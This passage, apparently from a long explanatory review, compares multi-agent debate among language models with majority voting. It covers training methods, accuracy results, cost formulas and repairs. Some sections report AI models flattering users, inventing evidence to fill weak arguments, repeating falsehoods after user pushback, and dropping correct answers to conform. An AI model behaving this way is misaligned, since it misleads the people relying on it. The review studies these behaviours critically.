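Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, first tried Du and colleagues' original method on small, freely available models and found little benefit. The copies often dropped a correct answer for another copy's confident mistake, or preferred the longer of two explanations. The researchers therefore wrote a stricter prompt that required each copy to say why its own answer might be wrong, point out a flaw in two other copies' reasoning, and add at least one new step of reasoning if it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school maths problems, this cut the rate at which copies switched to a wrong answer without new reasoning from 28% to 13%. It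 also raised the accuracy of debate by an average of 3.7 points.

They then trained a single model with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded it mostly for matching the answer that the debaters had agreed on, so the training didn't need an answer key. Across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), accuracy on GSM-Plus rose by an average of 8.9 points. The smallest model improved from 42.0% to 55.9%. On average, the trained models working alone beat a debate between three untrained copies by 2.4 points. The gains were smaller on easier maths problems, where one model got worse, and the results on science questions were mixed. A second round of debate and training added little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

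It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the debates. When Srivastava and colleagues trained only on problems that the copies had debated, accuracy was 4.4 points lower than when they also included problems on which all the copies had agreed immediately. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but the result still shows that the model also learned from problems that involved no argument. This training also rewards a wrong answer if the debaters agree on it.

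Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, avoid that problem by training on maths problems with known answers. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. A program picks two of them, usually one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. The model reads both and solves the problem again, several times.
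4. The training rewards correct answers from both the first and the second attempt.

They compared self-debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the first attempt. They averaged the accuracy of their largest model, Qwen3-8B-Base (8 billion parameters), over four maths tests. After ordinary training, a debate between five copies was right 53.6% of the time, slightly below the 54.2% from a vote on the copies' first answers. After self-debate training, the debate scored 61.6% and the vote 56.7%. A single copy working alone scored 56.3%, up from 52.7% after ordinary training. Some of that gain may come from extra practice, because self-debate training gives the model up to eight more attempts at each problem. But extra practice at solving problems alone wouldn't obviously explain why debate started to beat the vote.

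Liu and colleagues explain the change by extending a mathematical model from *Debate or Vote*, in which debate on its own leaves a copy's expected accuracy unchanged. They add a term for what a copy learns by criticising the solutions it reads. Let *p* be the probability that a copy gives the right answer. If the copies are equally accurate on average, the expected value of *p* after another round is

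*p* + δ / *W*,

where *W* is the total weight of the evidence that the copy has taken into account, including the new round. The term δ is positive if criticising the solutions moves the copy towards the right answer, and zero if it makes no difference on average. This is the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones that the 80% figure stood for in the earlier example, and self-debate training is meant to improve it.

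The model also implies that debates should be short. *W* grows with every round, so the gains shrink. The copies also read increasingly similar text and begin to make the same mistakes, which makes their final vote less useful. By Liu and colleagues' formula, five copies whose answers correlate at 0.5 count as only 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent copies. On three of their four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts.

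### Models that already argue with themselves

Most of the earlier experiments used models that answered quickly. Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this reasoning already resembles a debate.

They collected the reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems, and used another model to look for signs of conversation. After adjusting for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a question followed by its answer 35 percentage points more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the same training in reasoning. It also included a switch to a different approach 21 points more often. On a chemistry problem, for instance, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection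 to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight to a wrong answer.

To test whether this behaviour improves accuracy, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it played a number game. In the game, the model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it can do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying a pattern associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

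In another experiment, they trained a small model on the same game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output came to include more self-questioning and conflicting ideas, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems.

These experiments are good evidence that doubting an answer and trying alternatives help, but weaker evidence that a model needs several distinct voices. Kim and colleagues count phrases like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a person checking a sum alone might say the same thing. Amplifying the surprise pattern also made the model check its results against the target more often, which could account for much of the improvement.

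Either way, an outside debate probably has less to add to a model that already does this. What it can still offer is a fresh start. A single chain of reasoning builds on everything the model has written so far, including its mistakes, while separate copies begin without them. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough by itself. In three models that had already learned to reason through ordinary reinforcement learning, a round of debate changed average accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.8 points compared with a vote on the first answers. After self-debate training, the gain was between 1.7 and 4.9 points. (Another approach, in *Mixture of Debaters* (2026), builds the debate into a single model by routing the work between its internal parts.)

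All of these gains were on problems with definite answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested whether models could judge which of two critiques of an argument was better, using 856 pairs. Letting the models reason first didn't help much. On questions like these, spotting a mistake may not be much easier than avoiding one, so the case for debate is weaker.

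## The case that models only produce convincing rebuttals

Andrej Karpathy (2026), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, drafted a blog post and spent four hours improving its argument with a language model. He was very pleased with the result, but then he asked the model to argue the opposite. By his own account, it demolished his argument and changed his mind. Sceptics expect this to happen with almost any claim. If a model can always write a convincing rebuttal, then getting one is no reason to change one's mind.

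Karpathy himself drew a milder conclusion. He thinks models' skill at arguing in almost any direction is useful for forming opinions, as long as people ask for more than one direction and watch out for sycophancy. He didn't say in his post what the argument was about, so nobody else can judge which side was right. The draft may have been wrong, or the model might have persuaded him to return to his original view if he had asked it to answer the rebuttal. Still, the episode suggests that a model can help with a draft for hours without raising strong objections that it could have produced on request.

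### When a rebuttal is evidence

Suppose a person is 70% sure of a claim, and a model writes convincing rebuttals to 90% of true claims and 95% of false ones. Of 1,000 such claims, about 700 are true and 300 are false. The model writes convincing rebuttals to 630 of the true claims and 285 of the false ones. After reading a convincing rebuttal, the person should still be about 69% sure of the claim (630 / 915).

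Now suppose the model can write convincing rebuttals to only 20% of true claims but 90% of false ones. That makes 140 true claims and 270 false ones, so a convincing rebuttal should lower the person's confidence to 140 / 410, or about 34%. In general, if *p* is the initial confidence, *t* the rate for true claims and *f* the rate for false ones, the new confidence is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

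If a model is as likely to produce a convincing rebuttal to a true claim (*t*) as to a false one (*f*), then even a brilliant rebuttal gives a reader no reason to change their confidence in the claim. Rebuttals help a reader judge a claim only if they tend to be weaker when the claim is true.

Both rates depend on the reader and on how well the model argues. A mortgage broker might see through a bad argument that would convince most households, so the same rebuttals could be informative to the broker and nearly useless to the household. If a more capable model is more persuasive on both sides, both rates move towards 100% and a convincing rebuttal becomes weaker evidence. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspected something like this when arguing for every answer helped their largest models least.

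### Why true claims may attract strong rebuttals

Asking a model for the opposing case fixes its conclusion in advance. In *i love to be right*, Ruben describes asking Claude every week to argue against everything in his draft newsletter. One week the newsletter was about this habit, and the critique was so persuasive that he almost rewrote the whole piece. A reader commented that the model would have done the same if he had said the opposite. That is plausible, but Ruben didn't check whether a draft arguing the opposite would have drawn an equally good critique.

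Ephektikoi, in *Reason*, compares a model's skill at arguing to a sophist's, on the grounds that a model can argue both sides with equal fluency and cannot tell which is true. The second point is too strong, because GPT-4o judged most of Freedman and colleagues' medical claims correctly when asked directly. A model often has information about which side is right, but an instruction to argue one side does not require it to use that information.

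Training may make this worse. Research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, described in Centrum.cz's *„No přesně!“*, found that people rating answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, quoted in Willison 2025), a problem to which a training signal based on users' ratings had contributed. Such a model may criticize a draft as readily as it praised it if the user wants criticism.

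A model may also give up a correct answer under pressure. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports on research at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected obvious falsehoods but repeated them after a few rounds of pushing. The university adds that AI companies have made substantial changes since then, so current models may resist pressure better.

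A model can also invent evidence. Someone arguing for the better of two mortgages can usually find enough real points to fill a page, while someone arguing for the worse one may run out. If the model fills the gap with a made-up statistic about what past borrowers paid, the weaker case will look as well supported as the stronger one. Made-up evidence should therefore help rebuttals of true claims more than rebuttals of false ones, which makes rebuttals uninformative about whether a claim is true. Readers can undo some of this by ignoring evidence they can't check.

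A model can miss the same fact when it argues each side of a question. Suppose it wrongly assumes that a variable loan never carries a charge for early repayment. It will leave the charge out of the cases for and against the loan, and a second copy of the model will probably do the same. The rebuttal of a false claim then misses the most important objection, and a reader who has seen two long, apparently opposed arguments may think that nothing is missing.

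### Checking an answer without new facts

Another objection is that a model arguing with itself receives no new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its answer without outside feedback. The models of the time struggled to do this on reasoning problems, and their answers sometimes got worse.

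Reasoning models often check their own work, but in one study these checks rarely changed their answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find where an answer first appeared in each chain of reasoning, then looked at whether later checks changed it. Over 90% of those checks left the answer as it was, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

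A check should confirm an answer that is already right, so the 90% figure is not as bad as it sounds. A better measure is the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the final one, which was only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, although checking took up 17% to 48% of the text. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. When Kang and colleagues trained two other models on examples with more checking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, but nearly all the gain came from better first answers.

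This is consistent with the finding that doubt and changes of approach help reasoning models, because much of that can happen before the first answer appears. It suggests that doubts raised after a model has settled on an answer are less useful, and a both-sides prompt usually asks for those later doubts.

Several other studies also found that models rarely correct their own mistakes by reconsidering them. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterward, and all five fixes were to formatting. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection removed few errors, and that reasoning models corrected themselves less well in later attempts at a problem than in their first. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), most models corrected fewer than 5% of their wrong answers when forced to reconsider them, and giving them outside information worked better.

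Self-correction can sometimes be improved, however. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* also found that asking for richer reflection could fix some failed corrections, and *Med-REFL* (2025) reports that training can teach a model to recover from a flawed start on medical questions.

The objection is also weaker when a person will read the argument. A lack of new information limits how much a model can improve its own answer, but its rebuttal can still contain information that is new to the user. A household that has never heard of early repayment charges, for example, learns about them if the model mentions them.

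### Debaters that grow more confident

If debaters responded to the strength of each other's arguments, strong opposition should make at least one of them less confident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this in 60 debates between ten models, on six policy questions adapted from a schools debating championship. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after every speech the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

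Only one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. One side may have had an easier case, but that should raise one debater's estimate and lower the other's equally, leaving the average at 50%.

The same thing happened when models debated identical copies of themselves:

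| Debate | After opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Identical copies, asked to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The last row is encouraging because one sentence in the prompt cut the rise from 11 points to 3. But the models still finished at 70% against evenly matched opponents.

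The paper uses the figure 61.7% in two ways. The abstract reports that both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates. The detailed results show that this figure covers only the 60 debates between different models, in 37 of which both sides finished above 75%. Across all 240 debates in the four main set-ups, the share was 32.5%. The text also reports that both sides finished above 50% in 61.7% of all 240 debates, but this leaves out debates in which one side was moderately confident and the other very confident. Including them raises the share to 87.5%.

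The models were estimating their chance of winning, which is different from the chance that their side was right. A debater can reasonably expect to win with a bad case if it thinks the judge is easily persuaded, although the two debaters can't both reasonably expect to win. The bets were also an imperfect measure because a losing debater gave up its stake to its opponent, and under such a rule the most profitable bet isn't generally the true probability. The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges avoids this problem. Still, when Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare the bets with the debaters' private reasoning, the two matched in at least 83% of cases in every set-up.

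People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. A debater's overconfidence may not matter much when a judge makes the decision. It is a bigger problem when a user asks a model which of its own arguments won, particularly if the model has just written one of them. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

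### Disagreement on request

A more recent experiment, in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, let the models choose their own positions. Chen Qian gave groups of two or three models 50 survey questions about political and social issues, which have no agreed right answer. The groups included several versions of GPT-5.6 and two models from other developers. The models each chose an answer and then replied to one another. Before each reply, the model received an instruction to look for common ground, an instruction to test the other's position and avoid easy agreement, or one that didn't specify a tone.

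Telling the models to be friendly or hostile had a large effect on what they wrote but hardly changed their answers to the survey questions. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Qian found that a model's last survey answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

In one debate, both models completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, one attacked two of the other's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both criticisms and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. This was sensible, since the conclusion didn't depend on either reason. It also shows why a lively exchange is poor evidence that a model has reconsidered the question.

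Many of the models may have had little reason to change their answers, because without any instruction about tone they already agreed strongly with most of what they read. Qian therefore ran a second experiment, privately instructing one model to oppose the central point of the other's message. Replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the models that faced this opposition changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

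The arguments did have some less visible effect. Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement from 1 to 7, and forced opposition lowered its average rating from 6.8 to 5.5, about two and a half times the drop in the natural debates. The ratings from Inkling, the other model tested this way, barely changed.

Models sometimes conceded. When one reported strong agreement with an objection to its previous answer, it usually changed its answer, although there were only 55 such cases across the two-model debates. In one, the objection was that people ordinarily read the survey question differently, which the model hadn't considered. Qian suggests that such cases are rare because the models all start with the same prompt and similar knowledge, and that giving them different information or tools would help more than telling them to disagree. The study didn't test this.

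The experiment also didn't measure whether the final answers were any good. A model should keep its answer when the objection is bad, and on questions with right answers, models sometimes give way too easily, even to a wrong majority. The experiment does show that an instruction can make models disagree a great deal without reconsidering much, so the amount of argument in a transcript is a bad guide to how carefully they weighed the question.

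### Comparing the two cases

Defenders of both-sides prompts can accept most of this and still find rebuttals useful, partly because a weak rebuttal is evidence for the claim. In the first example above, the model convincingly rebuts 90% of true claims and 95% of false ones, so it fails on 70 of the 700 true claims and 15 of the 300 false ones. A person who asks for the strongest possible rebuttal and gets a weak one should therefore raise their confidence in the claim from 70% to 70 / 85, or about 82%. If the model convincingly rebuts only 20% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a weak rebuttal should raise confidence to about 95%.

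This assumes that the model gave the strongest rebuttal it could. A weak rebuttal is much less reassuring if the model tends to avoid criticising the user, or if it missed the best objection because of a blind spot. Weak rebuttals are also rare in the first example, where the model produces one only 85 times in 1,000.

The more important reply is that readers can compare a rebuttal with the case it answers, as well as ask whether it is convincing. Suppose a model can write a convincing case for and against every claim, so that the existence of either case is worthless as evidence. A reader who compares the two and picks the correct one 80% of the time still learns a lot. If that reader began 70% confident in the claim, they should move to about 90% after picking the case for it, or to about 37% after picking the rebuttal. A reader who does no better than chance should stay at 70%.

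Karpathy's account ends with the rebuttal, without a reply to it. For a fairer comparison, the household in the mortgage example could ask for a case for each loan in separate chats, without saying which loan it prefers. It could then give each chat the best objection from the other and ask for replies of the same length. Some of the points should turn out to be weak. If the only defense of the variable loan against a possible $2,100 payment is that rates probably won't rise that far, the household's decision depends on that risk.

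It is harder to say how often such a comparison picks the right side, and the rate probably varies by subject. Freedman and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging. GPT-4o was still right about most medical claims when its verdicts depended entirely on the arguments, though less often than when it answered directly. It therefore probably didn't rate the arguments for true and false claims as equally strong.

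Policy questions look less promising. Prasad and Nguyen had a panel of six AI judges decide who had won debates between models. The judges often disagreed with each other, and could change their verdicts when asked about the same debate again. The side opposing the motion also won about 70% of the time, even though the researchers had tried to make the motions balanced. The motions may have been harder to defend than intended, or the judges may have favoured whichever side was attacking. A user can guard against such a bias by having the model attack both positions.

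## Does debate beat asking several times and voting?

Debate often beats a single answer, but so does a majority vote over several answers, which takes less compute. A fair test therefore compares debate with a vote that uses a similar amount of compute.

When there are two possible answers, five independent replies that are each right 60% of the time give a right majority about 68% of the time. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the full sum is

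10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Shared errors can remove this gain. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half is right 60% of the time overall. A vote of five raises its accuracy to 99% on the first half but lowers it to 16% on the second, so its overall accuracy falls to 58%. More replies don't solve the problem. Five replies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than two, by a formula that also appears in *Hear Both Sides*.

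Debate could beat voting when most copies of the model make the same mistake. A vote will repeat the mistake, but in a debate, one copy with a good argument might lead the others to change their answers.

### What a debate costs

The copies in a debate have to read one another's replies as well as write their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent replies the same amount of text would buy. If *K* copies debate for *T* rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the number is

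*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the length of a reply as a share of the question and reply together. The first term counts the replies that the copies write, and the second counts what they read from each other. If *r* is 0.8, three copies debating for two rounds cost as much as about 11 independent replies, and five copies cost as much as 26.

A language model usually uses fewer resources to read text than to write it, so whether a comparison is fair depends on which resources are counted. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a rule that avoids some of this difficulty. If debate fails to beat a vote that used no more resources, the discussion added nothing useful. If debate wins, the result is inconclusive unless the vote used at least as many resources.

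### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* offers a mathematical explanation for why debate might not beat a vote. It assumes that each copy of the language model gives every possible answer a weight and chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose five copies all start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

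On average, three of the five answers are right. The weights then become 6 and 4, and each copy is still right 60% of the time. If four answers happen to be right, the weights become 7 and 3, and accuracy rises to 70%. If only two are right, accuracy falls to 50%. The lucky and unlucky cases balance exactly. In general, if a copy is right with probability *p*, its weights add up to *W* and it reads *n* answers, it expects to read *np* right ones. Its expected probability of being right is then

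(*pW* + *np*) / (*W* + *n*) = *p*.

The same is true in every later round. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value.

Discussion can make the final vote slightly worse. After one round, the copies have all read the same five answers, so they tend to give the same answer. In this example, a vote after the discussion is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote on the first answers.

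The calculation assumes that all copies start with the same beliefs, or at least that the answers a copy reads are right as often as its own. It also assumes that a copy counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so a correct proof and a confident mistake have the same influence. The paper extends the result to groups with different starting beliefs, using a measure of the group's collective belief, but keeps the assumption about reasons.

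Real debates break that assumption because the copies read whole solutions. Accuracy should rise if correct solutions are more persuasive than wrong ones, and fall if long or confident mistakes are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the first effect through training. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out gains from debate, but it does show that exchanging answers isn't enough to produce them.

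Voting mostly did better than debate in the paper's experiments. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, averaged 72.1% on seven tests when it answered alone, 76.9% with a vote of five and 73.8% with the best of nine debate set-ups. The corresponding averages for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The vote used only the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's, so it also needed less computation.

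The results behind these averages vary by model and task. On medical questions, all nine debate set-ups beat the vote for Qwen, by one to two points, but none did for Llama. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote but only 67% after three rounds in which every copy read all the others' responses. It scored 81% alone, so the discussion probably made its answers worse in this case.

### Comparisons at similar cost

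Early results were mixed. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several debate methods with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. Du and colleagues' debate method scored 64% on medical licensing questions, against 60% for voting, but voting led by 78% to 73% on another set of clinical questions. These were the best scores from many settings, and the debate methods were especially sensitive to them. Adjusting how readily the debaters agreed could put debate ahead of every other method in the study.

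*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared debate and voting as the budget grew. With six copies of a model, the two methods are identical for the first six replies. After that, the paper found that accuracy kept rising smoothly with more votes, while a second round of debate added noticeably less.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method did significantly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and voting usually did better still. On exam questions in many subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.1% with voting and 74.7% with the debate method of Du and colleagues. But with the same model, the debate methods beat a direct answer without step-by-step reasoning in 34 of 45 cases. Many earlier papers compared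 debate only with direct answers, which helps explain the gains they reported.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger comparison, with 23 freely available models. For each model, they compared a three-round debate between three copies to a vote on nine independent replies. Across two maths tests and two knowledge tests, the models averaged 80.4% alone, 84.4% with debate and 84.8% with voting. Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on three of the tests, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on the fourth, which covered common sense. The models also processed 3.4 times as much text with debate as with voting, mostly because the copies had to read each other's replies.

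One comparison initially put debate 1.8 points behind voting, but Ferreira and colleagues found that some transcripts had grown too long for the models to process. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. When the researchers reran those debates with room for longer transcripts, the gap shrank to less than 0.1 points. In other studies of long debates, researchers may have mistaken the same technical failure for a weakness of the method.

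Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, instead gave each method the same limit on how much it could write, 960 tokens per question. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) They tested two small models on school maths and on questions that require combining several facts. The scores are percentages:

| Model and test | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate |
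|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, combining facts | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral, combining facts | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, school maths | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, school maths | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate came first in only one of the four cases. Even there the comparison was uneven, because the methods had the same token limit but used different amounts. On questions about combining facts, a typical vote took between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and a typical debate took between 422 and 518. Ministral's voting score in maths was also oddly low, and Hu and colleagues suspect that they set the randomness of its replies too high for arithmetic.

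The best recent result for debate comes from a test with a larger model and more computing. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult exam questions, using up to about 20 times the computing needed for a single answer. The model scored 64.3% with a single answer, 68.7% with a vote among ten answers and 70.0% when four copies debated for two rounds. A related method called mixture-of-agents scored 71.4%. In this method, several copies answer, further copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a last copy combines them. Voting was still best when the computing was no more than three times that needed for a single answer.

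Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared the best score each method achieved on these questions. This gave debate more chances to get a lucky score, because it had two settings to vary, the number of copies and the number of rounds, while voting had only one. The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger, because its lead over voting was twice as large and its accuracy was still rising at the largest budget.

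Other evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from making several attempts. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), groups of debating copies of a model beat a single long chain of reasoning by 0.2 to 9.9 points, but voting gained just as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies and found that systems in which models communicate scored 4.2 points lower on average than voting or other baselines with a comparable budget. The nine include several studies described above, so this average doesn't independently confirm their results.

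Most of these experiments used small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the best models already answer nearly all such questions correctly, leaving little room for improvement. It is still unknown whether debate would help the best models on much harder problems.

### Giving up the right answer

During debate, a model that has the right answer often switches to the majority's wrong one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested this with ten teams of three, using different mixes of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each team voted before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, including all ten on common-sense questions. On exam questions, accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for a team of one Llama and two Mistrals, but rose from 57.8% to 63.4% for a team with one copy of each model.

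The debaters switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when neither of the other two agreed. The researchers then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. This didn't reduce the number of switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more.

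Models don't always conform. Qian's models rarely changed their positions on survey questions, and in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, debaters corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and dropped a right one in 4.0%. Yet debate only tied with voting. Voting already overrides many of the individual mistakes that debate corrects, so debate can correct individual copies without improving the team's final answer.

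Whether conformity hurts also depends on the copies' initial accuracy. Suppose a copy with a wrong answer corrects it 30% of the time after reading the others, and a copy with a right answer switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. If the copies start out 60% accurate, one round corrects 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of all answers and turns 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% from right to wrong, so accuracy rises to 66%. If they start out 90% accurate, the round corrects 3% and turns 9% wrong, so accuracy falls to 84%.

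Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the turning point is *c* / (*c* + *d*), where *c* is the rate at which copies correct wrong answers and *d* is the rate at which they drop right ones. Here *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.1, so the turning point is 75%. Copies that start below 75% accuracy improve and those that start above it get worse, even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to change as a right one. The formula treats both rates as fixed, but in real debates they depend on how many of the other copies agree.

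### Repairs

Most debates follow the same design, in which every copy reads every other copy's full reply and a vote decides. Motger and colleagues found that researchers had settled on this by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives. Several groups have since tried to improve on it:

| Repair | Change from a plain vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using different models | −1.0 |
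| Adding confidence scores to messages | −6.8 to +1.5 |
| Passing on mainly the messages that disagree | +1.1 to +5.9 |
| Debating only when three replies all differ | +1.7 and +4.7 |
| Overruling some majorities with a trained program | +1.7 |

The experiments used different models and questions, so the rows don't rank the repairs.

Different models should make different mistakes, which is a reason to mix them in a debate. Zhang and colleagues let each debater draw on a randomly chosen model, and this improved all the debate methods they tested. But a mixed team should be compared with a vote by the same mix of models. Ferreira and colleagues did this for 80 teams of three, and debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting on average, even though the mixed teams overturned a wrong first majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of identical copies. Asking each model a few times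 and counting the answers would have worked slightly better and been cheaper.

*Debate or Vote* tried to protect good answers by having copies keep, or sometimes adopt, the majority's answer from the previous round. This raised Qwen's average to about 76%, still just below the plain vote. In an artificial version, a program with access to the right answers kept copies from abandoning a correct answer, and the average rose to between 82% and 84%. That shows how much conformity can lower accuracy, but it exaggerates what a practical method could recover, because a copy that reached the right answer by luck could never lose it.

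Confidence scores could help if copies with right answers were usually more confident. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose each right answer adds 1.2 to the first weight and each wrong one adds 0.8 to the second. If three of the five answers are right, the weights become 6.6 and 3.6, and the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to about 65%. But models are often confident when they are wrong. *Hear Both Sides* includes a test in which each message carried a score based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. The results ranged from 1.5 points better than a plain vote to 6.8 points worse, depending on the model.

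Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of the other models' confidence. The training rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. They also start each debate from a varied selection of answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. They report that these methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks, though the methods require extra training and extra initial answers.

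Filtering selects which replies the copies read. If four copies give one answer and a fifth gives another, the four replies mostly repeat each other and outweigh the fifth. *Hear Both Sides* proposes having another copy of the model select the replies that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and pass them on unchanged. The debaters also see confidence scores and the result of the last vote. Compared with a plain vote, average accuracy on six tests rose by 5.9 points for the smallest of four models and by between 1.1 and 2.7 points for the others. These are the most encouraging figures in the table, although some of the gain may come from the extra replies that the debate and the filter require.

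Debating only when it is likely to help uses less compute. *iMAD* (2025) does this because a single answer is often already right, and a debate may replace it with a wrong one. Hu and colleagues started a debate only when three independent replies all differed. On questions that required combining facts, this beat a plain vote by 4.7 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral. But it beat the better of always voting and always debating by only 1.3 and 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

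Disagreement among the answers is also an incomplete guide to when a debate would help. The paper's abstract says that the vote had been unanimous but wrong in 66% of the cases where debate helped, but its detailed results for Llama point to a lower figure. Debate corrected 47 wrong votes, of which 17 (36%) were unanimous and 14 were split two to one. Together, these two groups make up 66%. By either figure, a rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ would miss most of the cases in which debate would have helped Llama.

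The last repair keeps the debate the same but changes how the votes are counted. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final vote was right 74.3% of the time. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them. Always siding with the dissenter would have given the wrong answer on about three quarters of those questions.

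He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to recognise when the majority should be overruled. It used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments and how often the others had endorsed its reasoning. The program overruled the majority 48 times and was right in 39 of them, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates instead, it overruled the majority 164 times and was wrong in 94, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The program's 1.7-point gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose how readily it overruled the majority separately for each set of questions, using the same results on which they scored it. With one setting for all six sets, the gain was 1.1 points. The majority vote was also taken after a debate, so the study doesn't show that debating and then overruling beats a vote on independent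 answers.

### When there is nothing to count

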